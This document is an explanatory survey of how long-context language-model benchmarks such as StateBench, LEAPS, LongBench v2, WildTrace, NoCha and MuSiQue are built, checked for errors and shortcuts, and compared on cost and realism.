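Generated problems are also useful for comparing model designs, since the program can produce as much training data as needed. The researchers trained small models from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers, the design behind most language models, did not fully learn the swapping level even at the lengths they had trained on. Models with a recurrent component, which updates a running memory as it reads, solved the three easier levels at every length. They failed on swaps beyond the training lengths, some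 immediately and others at about ten times those lengths.

### The same problem in six formats

StateBench renders each problem in six text formats. The variables can be integers in code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, colored status lights, or "magic numbers" scattered through an essay as in RULER. In the cube format, for example, an assignment that copies a value becomes an instruction to paint cube 1 the same color as cube 3.

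The format made a surprisingly large difference. On write-once problems, where there is nothing to track, small pretrained models scored close to the maximum in the RULER format and close to chance in the spreadsheet format. Models with seven billion parameters also did better on long sequences in the RULER format. The researchers reported this comparison only for models up to that size, so it is unclear how much the format affects leading models.

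Testing only in the spreadsheet format would have suggested that the small models couldn't remember a value that never changes, while testing only in the RULER format would have suggested that they could do so almost perfectly. A program can easily write each problem in several formats, so a builder can report the score for each. In its main comparison of pretrained models, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives each model's best score across the six formats. That is a fair test of whether a model can do the task at all, but it overstates how well the model will do in a format that somebody else chooses.

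### Recall, state tracking and pattern learning

LEAPS, the benchmark by Yen and colleagues, covers recall, state tracking and pattern learning, in which a model makes a prediction from many observations. The researchers built six datasets each for state tracking and pattern learning, and measured recall with parts of RULER and HELMET. They tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

One of the state-tracking tasks is the game of following balls under cups. There are 100 tables with five cups and three balls each, and after a long series of swaps the model has to locate the balls on one table. In another task, called Orderbook, ten simulated traders place and cancel orders in a market, and the model has to calculate how many shares a new order would trade and at what average price.

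Generated data also helps in testing pattern learning. In one task, two simulated players play rock-paper-scissors, each following a hidden strategy, and the model has to give the probabilities of each player's next move. The builder can get the exact probabilities from the program. With a record of real games, the builder would know only which move came next and would need many such moves to tell a good forecast from a lucky one.

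Half of the 12 datasets use recent real data. Yen and colleagues collected code changes made in 2026, online chess games from January to May 2026, and forecasting questions dated 24 May 2026, along with news articles published up to that date. Anyone can repeat the process with newer data.

At 512,000 tokens, the five leading models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often did no better than a naive guess on the cup game and Orderbook, as with counting coins in piles. The naive guess was a random position for each ball in the cup game, and the quantity and price mentioned in the question for Orderbook. The models also barely beat the naive guess on several forecasting tasks. Yen and colleagues asked these models only 50 questions per dataset, so small differences between the models mean little.

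Some of these scores look respectable only if they aren't compared with the naive guess. The coin task gives partial credit according to how close the answer is, and in one follow-up test the models scored around 60% at 128,000 tokens, less than they would have got by repeating the starting numbers. When the researchers raised the share of swaps among the operations from 10% to 90% in the same test, scores on short inputs fell by as much as half. This is consistent with StateBench, which places swaps at its hardest level.

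Several open models that reason in writing before they answer failed some tasks because they tracked every swap one at a time and ran out of tokens. Two of them did much worse than the base models they were trained from. Raising the reasoning limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 mostly did not.

### Real sentences in a generated collection

A builder can also have a program arrange real text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) uses ten collections of short texts that people had already sorted into categories, such as positive and negative. A program draws texts from one collection, gives each a date and a user number, and puts them into one long list without their category labels. Questions ask which category is most common overall or among certain users' texts, or how the mix changed after a given date. The program finds the answers by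 counting the hidden labels.

Nearly every line of the list is evidence, as in ETHIC, but the answer is a word, a date or a number. The program also picks a new mix of categories for each list, so a model that has memorized the original collection can't guess the answer from that collection's usual proportions.

A few wrong labels can greatly lower the score of a correct answer to a counting question. Bertsch and colleagues give an exact numerical answer 1 point and multiply that by 0.75 for each unit of error. If five texts had the wrong label, a reader who classified everything correctly might be off by five and get only 0.24 points. They therefore removed every text that two older models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, both misclassified, which was at most 0.635% of any collection. Many of the removed texts had clearly wrong labels, but others were just hard, so the filter also made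 the task somewhat easier.

Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The researchers found that the models had trouble picking out the relevant lines and combining the results, but not classifying the texts.

### Real documents with a database behind them

For questions about long real documents, a builder can compute the answers from a database of facts in those documents. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, did this with documents about finance, education and real estate:

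1. Three language models read each document several times and extracted set fields, such as a company's revenue. The researchers kept a value only if it had a clear majority, and dropped the whole document if any field had none.
2. A program combined the records into one table, with a row for each company or university.
3. People wrote question templates, such as which companies have higher basic than diluted earnings per share, and a language model reworded them.
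4. A language model translated each question into SQL, a language for querying databases, and the database returned the answer.

The tested models receive only the question and the full documents. The inputs come in four lengths, which average from 92,500 to 7.8 million tokens. At the shortest length, GPT-5 scored 82% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51% at about 905,000 tokens. It scored 17% when it received only the passages a search system selected, so a few passages were rarely enough to answer the question.

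Lu and colleagues call the answers 100% accurate, which is too strong. A database doesn't miscalculate, but it will return a wrong answer if the table has a wrong number or the question is mistranslated. The researchers had people check 2,000 records from the two groups of documents where models did the extraction. The checkers disagreed with 5.9% of the records in one group and 1.0% in the other, and second reviewers sided with the models every time. Finding no errors in 2,000 records is a very good result, but it could also happen if 0.15% of records were wrong. At that rate, more than a third of questions about 300 documents would involve at least one bad record, although not every bad record would change the answer. The check also didn't cover the translation of questions into SQL.

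Other builders use records that already exist. For *SciTrek*, Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025) assembled collections of full scientific articles, from 64,000 to one million tokens, and built a database of their titles, authors and references. They wrote SQL templates and had a language model turn the queries into ordinary questions. To check a question, they had it translated back into SQL to see whether the meaning had changed. One question asks how many articles are cited by others in the collection but cite none of them. The best model got 46.5% of answers exactly right at 128,000 tokens.

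Li and colleagues also asked the same questions with the database tables in place of the articles, and accuracy rose sharply. So the models could do the counting and sorting, and most of the difficulty lay in extracting facts from long articles and keeping track of them. Each question's SQL query also records the operations needed to answer it. Comparing the errors with the queries showed that models were especially weak on conditions containing "not".

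*LEDGER* (2026) applies the same idea to company annual reports, which average about 126,000 tokens. The researchers check about 30 figures per company and year against the machine-readable accounts that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so no model has to extract the correct answers.

The database limits what a builder can ask. Financial filings would supply sales figures for a question like the one about the renamed unit, but a table of about 30 standard figures is unlikely to record that a unit changed its name or that its head resigned. SciTrek's questions are all about titles, authors and references, not the science. Li and colleagues admit that people would not naturally ask some of them.

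A similar approach works wherever somebody has kept careful records of a long text. For the second half of their benchmark, Bertsch and colleagues used transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show where people play *Dungeons & Dragons*. Fans had logged the dice rolls and spells in every episode by hand. The questions cover one to 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens.

### Hiding facts in matching prose

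Benchmark builders who want facts that no model could know must invent them, and the surrounding text should not make them stand out. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents LongBioBench, whose input consists entirely of fictional biographies. The benchmark gives each person six attributes, such as a birth date and a hobby, and inserts them into sentences that people wrote. One or more biographies contain the evidence, and the rest serve as distractors. Some questions ask for an attribute, while others ask the model to rank people by age or find two people a given number of years apart.

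To test how much the surrounding text matters, the researchers put the same biographies into Paul Graham's essays, the usual filler for the needle test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a small open model, did better when the surrounding text was essays than when it was other biographies. The gap was 7.9% when the model had to retrieve one attribute, and 28.3% and 88.9% on harder versions that required retrieving more. A benchmark with essays as filler would have greatly overestimated what this model could do.

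Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the clash between the biographies and the essays, which makes the evidence easy to spot. The gap also reflects competing facts, since a list of biographies contains hundreds of other people's birth dates and an essay about startups contains none. In a separate test, the researchers found that scores fell as distractors became denser. To separate the effects of matching style and competing facts, a builder could use fictional biographies that leave out the attribute in question.

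*LongReason* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing short reasoning problems instead. For example, a puzzle might say that Alice did not score higher than Bob and that Bob did not score higher than Charlie, then ask who came first. GPT-4o separates the facts from the question, leaving a name or an event in the question that refers back to them, and expands each fact into a separate passage. A program inserts these passages at random points among unrelated texts, which GPT-4o has rewritten so that their style does not stand out. GPT-4o also checks that the long version still means the same as the short one, and gets up to five tries at each step. The researchers made 794 multiple-choice questions this way for less than $200, not counting the work of the people who collected the original problems.

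Because each question exists in several versions, a builder can see where accuracy drops. The table shows the percentage of questions that two 2024 models answered correctly.

| Version of the question | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original short problem | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Facts expanded into passages, no filler | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| 8,000 tokens with filler | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| 128,000 tokens with filler | 78.8 | 73.4 |

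Gemini's score fell about 13 points when the problems were expanded to 8,000 tokens, and did not fall further at greater lengths. A builder who compared only the original problems with the 128,000-token versions would have attributed the drop to length. The rewriting may also have spoiled some questions. Ling and colleagues checked 20 problems that Gemini solved in the short version but not in the expanded one, and found that the expansion had introduced an error or ambiguity in three. That suggests the rewriting explains a small part of the drop, although with only 20 cases the true share could be as high as a third. Ling and colleagues also point out that most of their questions take only a few steps and depend on a small part of the input.

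### Do scores on generated text carry over to real documents?

Some generated tests predict performance on realistic tasks much better than others. Yang and colleagues compared models' scores on two generated benchmarks at 128,000 tokens with their scores on HELMET, whose tasks are more realistic. The correlation was 0.853 for LongBioBench and 0.559 for RULER. Both benchmarks are entirely artificial, so program-generated text can evidently be useful for prediction. But the LongBioBench correlation is based on only 12 models, so the real difference between the two benchmarks could be much smaller.

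Li and colleagues defend their artificial questions by arguing that a model that can't count authors is unlikely to manage a deeper analysis. This is plausible, but it doesn't always hold. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, did better than GPT-5 nano and o4-mini on the *Critical Role* transcripts but worse than random guessing on the generated lists in the same benchmark. On the lists, it tried to label every line before deciding which ones mattered, and 56.3% of its responses contained no answer. The lists exposed a real weakness, but someone choosing a model to analyze transcripts would have been wrong to reject DeepSeek-R1 because of them.

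The cup game in LEAPS also looks like a poor predictor of performance on other tasks. Across 23 models, scores on it had little correlation with scores on any of the other datasets. The simulated machine-learning project, where the model reads a log of commands and chooses a useful next one, is just as artificial, but scores on it correlated with scores on several tasks that use real data, including chess and forecasting.

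A builder can sometimes check whether real documents make the same demands as generated ones. StateBench did this with CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions, by measuring the share of steps at which a changed value could affect the output, as it had for its own sequences. This share was very low or very high for many of the functions. Real code therefore includes both the kind of tracking that leading models do well and the kind they fail at, though these functions are far shorter than StateBench's longest sequences.

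Generated text is hard to replace for finding out why a model fails, because nobody could find four real court files that differ only in whether values are overwritten or swapped. It is less reliable for predicting which of two models will do better on real court files, or by how much. Jain and Velingker's near-misses, for example, did much less harm in lists made from real documents than in random strings. Before using a generated benchmark to choose between models, a builder should check that the models rank the same way on a smaller set of real documents of the intended kind.

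## Writing questions about real documents

A real archive doesn't come with a table where a program can look up the answer. If the harbor papers came from an actual port, someone would have to read them to learn that Ferris ran the north warehouse when the *Marigold* docked. Reading all 400,000 tokens, or about 300,000 words, would take some 20 hours.

Benchmark builders divide question writing between people and models in three main ways. People can write the questions, models can draft them for people to check, or a program can search the text for connected evidence before a model writes a question.

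### People write the questions

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *LongBench v2*, had 97 students and graduates of leading universities write multiple-choice questions. The writers usually brought documents they had read or used themselves, such as research papers, textbooks and novels. Each question went through up to five steps:

1. The writer uploads one or more documents. The website rejects anything shorter than 8,192 words or too similar to an earlier upload.
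2. The writer adds a question, four options, the correct answer and the passages that support it.
3. Three models, GPT-4o mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash, try the question. If all three get it right, it goes back to the writer as too easy.
4. A reviewer, one of 24 people picked from the same group, tries the question with the files open and may search them. The question also goes back if the reviewer solves it within three minutes, finds that it breaks the rules, or disagrees with the answer after seeing the writer's evidence.
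5. The writer revises the question and submits it again. After five failed revisions, the team drops it.

The rules forbid questions that only require finding one fact, counting many things or knowing a specialist subject. They also forbid questions made awkward merely to slow the reviewer down, which matters because writers were paid more for difficult questions. Writers earned 100 yuan for each question that passed and nothing for those that failed. They could earn up to 50 yuan more for using a long document, and the same for a question that at least two of the three models got wrong and the reviewer could not solve in ten minutes. Reviewers received 25 yuan per question. The project cost about 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) and took more than two months.

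Reviewers sent back 15% of submissions: 7% were too easy, 4% broke the rules and 4% had a wrong answer. Writers could fix rejected questions, so 15% isn't the share that the team finally discarded. Bai and colleagues don't report that share, or how many questions failed the check with the three models.

The models used to check the questions could read only 128,000 tokens, so the team cut the middle out of longer documents. A model may have failed a question because the evidence was missing, which means an easy question about a very long book could pass the check. The reviewer's three-minute test would catch some of these questions.

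The final benchmark has 503 questions about documents of 8,000 to two million words, with a median of 54,000. Of these, 175 are about a single document and 125 about several. The rest cover learning from a long manual or word list (81), computer code (50), long conversations (39), and tables and other structured data (33). The researchers checked 70 questions and found that 68 had a fully correct answer. They estimate an error rate of about 3%, but two errors in 70 are also consistent with a rate of almost 10%. Because they checked each answer against the writer's evidence, they could have missed a contradicting passage elsewhere in the document.

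### What the human score means

The human baseline for LongBench v2 also comes from the reviewers' attempts. They scored 53.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reviewers could give up on a question after 15 minutes, and did so on 8% of them. Reading the median document would take over three and a half hours. The baseline therefore shows how often an educated person with a search box finds the answer in 15 minutes, and someone who had read the whole document might do much better.

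The three-minute rule lowered the human baseline further by removing questions that the reviewers solved quickly. Reviewers also got the same fee whether or not they answered correctly. On questions about several academic papers, they scored 22%, below the guess rate. So a model that beats the human baseline of 53.7% isn't necessarily better than a careful human reader.

When *LongBench v2* came out in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score, 57.7%, and GPT-4o scored 50.1% without reasoning first. In 2026, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model, leads LLM Stats' leaderboard for the benchmark with 63.2%, and the 13 models listed average 54.3%. An open model would be unlikely to lead if the list included the newest commercial models, so the best score a current model could reach is probably higher.

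AA-LCR, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, also uses questions written by people. The main advantage is realism, since the writers know their documents and can ask what a real user might want to know. But the builder has little control over the mix of questions. In LongBench v2, the median document is 14,000 words for questions about one academic text and 167,000 for questions about code. A difference in score between short and long documents may therefore come from the kind of task rather than their length. LongBench v2 recommends comparing different models within one length range rather than one model across ranges.

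### Models draft and experts check

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used models to do most of the reading. It collected real documents in English and Chinese and gave them to five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The prompt specifies a type of task and asks for three questions, each with an answer, a rationale and a worked solution. The rationale explains which parts of the document the question uses and why only one answer is possible, and the solution cites the text that supports each step.

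A draft of the *Marigold* question would cite the letter, the minutes and the staff notice, so a checker could read three passages instead of a thousand pages. But it would cite only passages the model had found. If another notice had cancelled Ferris's appointment, a checker who followed the worked solution could easily approve a wrong answer.

People check each draft in three stages:

- *Compliance:* The question must fit the task type, rely only on the document and avoid matters of opinion. The checker may make small edits, but discards a question that needs more than that.
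- *Correctness:* The checker compares the answer and each step of the solution with the document, and again either makes small edits or discards the question.
- *Challenge:* The checker puts the question to the same five models. If all five answer correctly, the checker discards it unless it is "highly valuable". If at least one fails, the question stays.

The checker then picks the best surviving question, or moves on to another document if none survives. Finally, an expert reviews the choice and returns it for revision if necessary. The challenge rule, which drops questions that every model solves, also raises the share of wrong answer keys among the remaining questions.

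A separate answer review catches some of what a single draft misses. Two people independently check each part of the answer, then look through five models' answers for anything the key left out. In the harbor example, one of those answers might have included the notice that cancelled Ferris's appointment. An expert settles any doubt that either reviewer raises.

The benchmark has 1,500 questions, five for each combination of 25 tasks, two languages and six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Chen, Wu and colleagues sorted the questions into four difficulty levels by testing them on five strong, five middling and five weak models.

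| Level | Rule |
|---|---|
| Extreme | At most one strong model answers correctly |
| Hard | Not extreme, and at most one middling model answers correctly |
| Moderate | Not extreme or hard, and at most one weak model answers correctly |
| Easy | All other questions |

These levels describe how hard the questions were for models available in 2025, so they will become outdated as models improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 73.4%, followed by GPT-5 with 72.6%. Gemini averaged 51% on the extreme questions, mostly through partial credit, and gave a completely correct answer in at least one of three tries on only 11% of them.

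To test whether models help with writing questions, the researchers made questions about the same 50 documents in three ways, and three experts rated the results from 0 to 1. Questions that models drafted and people checked averaged 0.96, those that people wrote alone 0.95, and those that models wrote alone 0.90. The gap between the first two is small compared with the variation between questions. People working alone had the least accurate answers because they left out parts of multi-part answers. They also needed far more time as documents got longer, while the time for checking drafts rose slowly. So the main benefit of model drafts is that they make it practical to write questions about very long documents, with little or no loss of quality.

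This approach makes the benchmark somewhat less realistic. The documents are real, but the tasks come from a fixed list, and people would rarely ask some of them, such as putting the shuffled parts of a story back in order or ranking five common words by how often they appear. Others test search or counting more than reasoning. The advantage is that every length has the same tasks in the same numbers, so scores can be compared across lengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 74.5% at 8,000 tokens and 71.8% at 256,000. Models also scored 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that require the whole document than on tasks that require only part of it.

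### Finding the evidence before writing the question

If a person or model thinks of a question before looking for evidence, a single passage may answer it. In *WildTrace*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore first look for an *evidence trail*, a set of passages that are far apart in a document but together support a conclusion.

Their method would first cut the harbor papers into overlapping chunks of about 25,000 characters. A model would list the people, events, dates and quotations in each chunk and record where they appear. Rules and a model would then propose links between these records, such as one between the letter that mentions a regatta and the minutes that give its date. The researchers keep a link only if the surrounding text supports it. A program would search the remaining links for patterns and find the chain from the letter to the minutes to the staff notice. Only then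 would a model write the *Marigold* question, its answer and a list of the facts that earn points.

The program looks for seven kinds of trail. The table gives an example of each from the harbor papers, the number of questions in the final benchmark, and the average score of the 18 models the researchers tested.

| Kind of trail | Example | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: one passage leads to the next | Who ran the north warehouse on the day the *Marigold* docked? | 73 | 53–54% |
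| Intersection: several scattered conditions fit only one person or thing | Which clerk worked under both Dunn and Pell and also helped run the regatta? | 71 | 70% |
| Comparison: two cases share a feature | How did the reasons for replacing Dunn and Ferris differ? | 67 | 61% |
| Time order: the text tells events out of order | Did Dunn complain before or after the committee chose Ferris? | 71 | 53–54% |
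| Causes: several factors lead to one result | Which mistakes together caused the warehouse fire? | 67 | 53–54% |
| Hidden explanation: clues point to a reason that the text doesn't state | Why did Dunn stop signing the cargo lists? | 65 | 53–54% |
| Alternative outcome: the reader works out what would have happened | If the *Marigold* had docked a month later, who would have run the warehouse? | 67 | 49% |

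The researchers generated 3,506 candidate questions and kept 481, or 13.7%. The largest loss they report was the 38% of candidates they dropped because strong models recovered the core of the answer without the documents. They also dropped questions that could be answered from a single passage, and questions that strong models could not answer even with all the evidence. People then compared the remaining questions, answers and evidence with the source text.

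The 481 questions are about 214 texts, which include technical incident reports and little-known literature in English and Chinese. Most texts have between 50,000 and one million tokens. One question asks for a comparison of two episodes in a literary text of about 950,000 tokens. In both episodes, missing communication makes an innocent character look guilty. In one, an aunt burns the letters that would have cleared a young man. In the other, a marriage certificate and the story of some misdirected letters clear a young woman. The evidence for the first is about 9% of the way through the text and the evidence for the second about 80%, a dispersion of around 0.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained both episodes and earned 96.7% of the points. Qwen3.7-Plus described them as one general misunderstanding and earned 36.7%.

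Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the highest overall score, 75.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 followed with 72.6%, GPT-5.5 with 71.0% and GLM-5.2 with 70.9%. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Twelve models scored at least 60% and the other six no more than 42%. Limited context windows may explain much of that gap. MiniMax-M2.7, which came last with 28.9%, got no points for the 950,000-token text because the text was too long for it.

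The best models also did clearly worse on longer documents. The top six averaged 80% to 91% on each kind of trail in documents of up to 128,000 tokens, but 62% to 76% in documents of 724,000 to one million tokens. Each average comes from only 12 to 16 questions, so the differences between kinds of trail are uncertain. The kind of trail also explained only about 3% of the variation in individual scores.

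The WildTrace method lets the builder control what kind of reasoning a question requires while leaving the text unchanged. But a model reads the text first, so a connection it misses can never become a question. Dropping the questions that strong models fail even when given the evidence also removes some of the hardest reasoning, as it did in LURCH. The remaining questions read like exam questions, since few readers of a novel would ask for a comparison of two cases of missing communication.

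Grading also takes more work because models answer in their own words. This makes guessing much harder than with four options, but three other models must grade each answer against the list of facts that earn points. Chen, Liu and colleagues also had experts grade 60 answers. The experts' and models' scores differed by about 14 points out of 100 on average, although the grading models were neither more generous nor stricter overall.

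### Pairs of true and false claims

For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), readers wrote claims about novels they had already finished. The benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, which average 127,000 tokens. Each pair has one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character. For the harbor papers, a pair could be "Ferris ran the north warehouse when the *Marigold* docked" and "Dunn ran the north warehouse when the *Marigold* docked".

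The tester gives the model the whole book and one claim at a time, and the model judges whether the claim is true. The claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and the model earns credit only if it judges both correctly. Guessing gets half of single claims right but only a quarter of pairs. A model that works out 40% of the pairs and guesses the rest would score 70% on single claims and 55% on pairs. A model that always answers "true" would score 50% on single claims and 0% on pairs.

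Some models came close to the second case. With a simple prompt, the small open model Gemma-10M accepted 77.5% of the true claims but rejected only 18.7% of the false ones. It judged both claims correctly in 7.5% of pairs, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, judged about 77% of single claims correctly and got both claims right in 55.8% of pairs.

Pairs reduce credit for guessing, but a model can still be right for the wrong reason. Three of the researchers had read seven books and examined the explanations that models gave for correct judgments about them. Between 17% and 66% of the explanations contained errors, depending on the model.

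The false claims also make the answers easier to verify, because the two claims in a pair differ on a specific point. A second reader checked 152 claims from six of the books and agreed with 148 of the labels. Writers made six to ten pairs an hour and earned $3 to $5 per pair. The whole set cost only $3,330, including the checks, because the researchers didn't pay anyone to read a book. About 30% of the pairs include a claim that a model wrote, which also saved work.

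Readers wrote about whatever they found interesting, so the researchers couldn't control how much of the book each pair required. Annotators labeled 121 pairs and found that 12% needed only a sentence or two, 40% needed a longer passage and 48% needed the whole book. On average, the commercial models judged 60% of the sentence-level pairs correctly and 42% of the whole-book pairs.

### How to keep models from remembering the text

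Paired claims don't help if the model already knows the book. Karpinska and colleagues mostly used novels published in 2023 and 2024, which the models of the time were unlikely to have seen in training. Replacing the names in a novel is a less effective safeguard. When the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered novels in ∞Bench, the model recognized the originals and identified which names had changed.

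A benchmark built on new novels needs regular additions, because a model trained in 2026 may well have seen those novels, or at least reviews and summaries of them. In November 2024, the NoCha researchers added 164 claim pairs about 13 more books, according to the benchmark's page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. They keep most of the claims private so that nobody trains a model on them, which also means that outsiders can't check the answers.

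Recent books are usually under copyright, so Karpinska and colleagues could not publish the novels. Two Gemini models also refused to process some of the books, probably for copyright reasons, and returned no answer in about 48% of cases.

Old but little-known texts avoid the copyright problem, but a builder can't tell from a title what a model remembers or can infer from the question alone. WildTrace chose obscure literature and still had to drop 38% of its candidates after asking the questions without the documents. It also published its sources, questions and answers, so later models may train on them. LongBench v2 advised writers to avoid famous documents or ask unusual questions about them. Without the documents, GPT-4o still correctly answered 33.1% of the benchmark's questions overall and 40% of its single-document questions.

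### Comparing a model with itself

Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, avoided having to write an answer key for whole novels. They gave seven models 40 out-of-copyright novels, ten in each of four length ranges. The models had to summarize the plot with one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story. Each model also did these tasks one chapter at a time, and a program combined its chapter answers into an answer for the whole book. The score is how closely the model's answer from the full text matches this combined answer.

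The computing cost $600, and the method works for any novel with clear chapters. But it measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake both times gets full credit. Each model also has to meet a different standard, so the scores don't show which model understands novels best.

Hamilton and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that none of the seven models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek V3's summary score fell from 0.75 on the shortest novels to 0.30 on those over 128,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 at every length. The scores for character locations were at most 0.27 even for short novels, too low to show much about the effect of length.

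The researchers also tested memory by giving the models only the title and author. Summary scores fell by about a third and location scores fell to nearly zero, so those two tasks require the text. Time estimates were as good without the novel as with it. The models may have remembered the answers or guessed sensibly, but either way the time task doesn't measure reading.

### Choosing between realism, cost and control

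The four benchmarks with answer keys report their costs differently, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| Benchmark | Who writes the questions | Reported cost | Rejected questions | Checked sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | People who know the document | About 200 yuan ($27) per final question | 15% returned by reviewers, many probably fixed later | 68 of 70 answers correct |
| LongBench Pro | Five models, with people choosing and editing | 50 yuan ($7) per hour of work | Not reported | 97.3% of 300 answers correct |
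| WildTrace | Models, from evidence that a program found | Not reported | 86.3% discarded | No comparable figure |
| NoCha | Readers of the novel, with some help from models | $3.33 per pair | Not reported | 148 of 152 labels confirmed |

NoCha's low cost would be hard to repeat for court files or harbor records, which few people have read in full. At LongBench Pro's hourly rate, reading the harbor records once would cost about 1,000 yuan, or 50 yuan per question if the reader wrote 20 questions. But a builder learns less from 20 questions about one archive than from 20 questions about different archives, because a model that misreads one key document may answer many of that archive's questions wrong.

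For that reason, people who already know the documents are the best source of questions for a benchmark meant to predict how useful a model will be in a particular job. If the builder can't find such people, questions drafted by a model are a good substitute, as long as the checkers also search for evidence the drafts don't mention. The WildTrace method suits a builder who wants to know which kinds of reasoning a model fails at and can accept discarding six of every seven candidate questions.

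These methods all give less control than generated text, but some real documents let a builder vary length alone. NoCha includes four short-story collections, and Karpinska and colleagues tested the same claims with only the relevant story, about 21,000 tokens, and with the whole collection, about 129,000. The Gemini models did about equally well with both, but Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on claim pairs was up to 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection.

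## Testing each question for shortcuts

A question that seems to need several passages may need only one. Researchers showed this in 2019 and 2020 for multi-hop questions, which are meant to make a reader carry a fact from one passage to another. Most of their work was on HotpotQA, a collection of 113,000 human-written questions, each meant to draw on two Wikipedia articles. In its standard version, each question comes with the two paragraphs its writer used and eight distractors that a program picked because they share words with the question. HotpotQA's shortcuts also matter for long-context benchmarks, because RULER uses some of its questions and *HeadMem* (2026) lists it among the tasks in the first version of LongBench.

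### Two passages intended, one needed

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It read each question's ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and kept the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one. It scored 67.1 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest score the paper lists for any other model is 69.8.

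One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. The question's writer expected readers to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that its former name is "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without using the other paragraph. People could take such shortcuts too. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared name, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when one of the two intended paragraphs was missing.

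The researchers then sorted 100 of these questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had distractors that were too weak, as in the bonobo question. In 26, part of the question was unnecessary. For example, one asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company has only one founder. Eight were designed to need only one paragraph, and four had a wrong or ambiguous answer.

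When Min and colleagues mixed the two intended paragraphs with 500 others, the one-paragraph model still scored 53.1. A long-context benchmark can therefore have the same shortcut even if its documents are fifty times longer.

Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, measured how well ordinary models could do without connecting the evidence. For a question with two pieces of evidence, they ran the model twice, leaving out a different piece each time, and took the answer in which it was more confident. If that answer was right, the model didn't need to connect the two pieces. They called answering this way disconnected reasoning. XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, and all but 17.5 of those points could have come from disconnected reasoning. A much simpler model got about as many points from combining facts as XLNet did, so most of the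 apparent progress on the benchmark came from better use of shortcuts.

### How MuSiQue ties each step to the one before

The same group then built *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a collection meant to resist these shortcuts. They suppose that a model completes each step of a question correctly with probability *p*, and can get the last step right with probability *r* without doing the earlier ones. Working through all *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*k*, so reasoning does better than the shortcut only if *r* < *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, *p*^*k* is 0.66, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time does better than reasoning. Adding steps makes this worse unless the builder also lowers *r*.

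They lowered it by joining single-passage questions and testing each joint:

1. They took questions from five existing collections based on Wikipedia. They dropped any that none of five trained models could answer even partly, because these probably had faulty answer keys.
2. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. "Who was the first president of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) combine into "Who succeeded the first president of Namibia?"
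3. They asked the first question without any paragraph and dropped it if trained models could answer.
4. They blanked out the linking name in the second question, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and supplied the right paragraph among nine similar ones. If models could still find the answer, the second question did not depend on the first. Only 26.5% of second questions passed.
5. They chained the surviving pairs into questions of two to four steps. No component question, answer or paragraph in the training set appears in the test set.
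6. They gave each question 20 paragraphs. The distractors are paragraphs that serve as evidence for other questions.
7. Paid workers rewrote each chain as one natural question.

The process produced 24,814 questions and cost about $11,000 in wages. To find out which steps mattered, the researchers rebuilt the collection without some of them and tested a model that answers from a single paragraph.

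| Collection | F1 score of the one-paragraph model |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.8 |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 |
| MuSiQue with distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 |
| MuSiQue without the tests in steps 3 and 4 | 59.2 |
| MuSiQue with a random split between training and test | 85.1 |

People scored 78.0 on MuSiQue, so 32.0 is low but not negligible. A model that worked through the steps one at a time scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. A model that answered in one go scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps. By the calculation above, scores should fall with each added step if a model works through them all, and stay level if it skips the intermediate steps. Level scores can have other causes, but they give builders a reason to check the questions for shortcuts.

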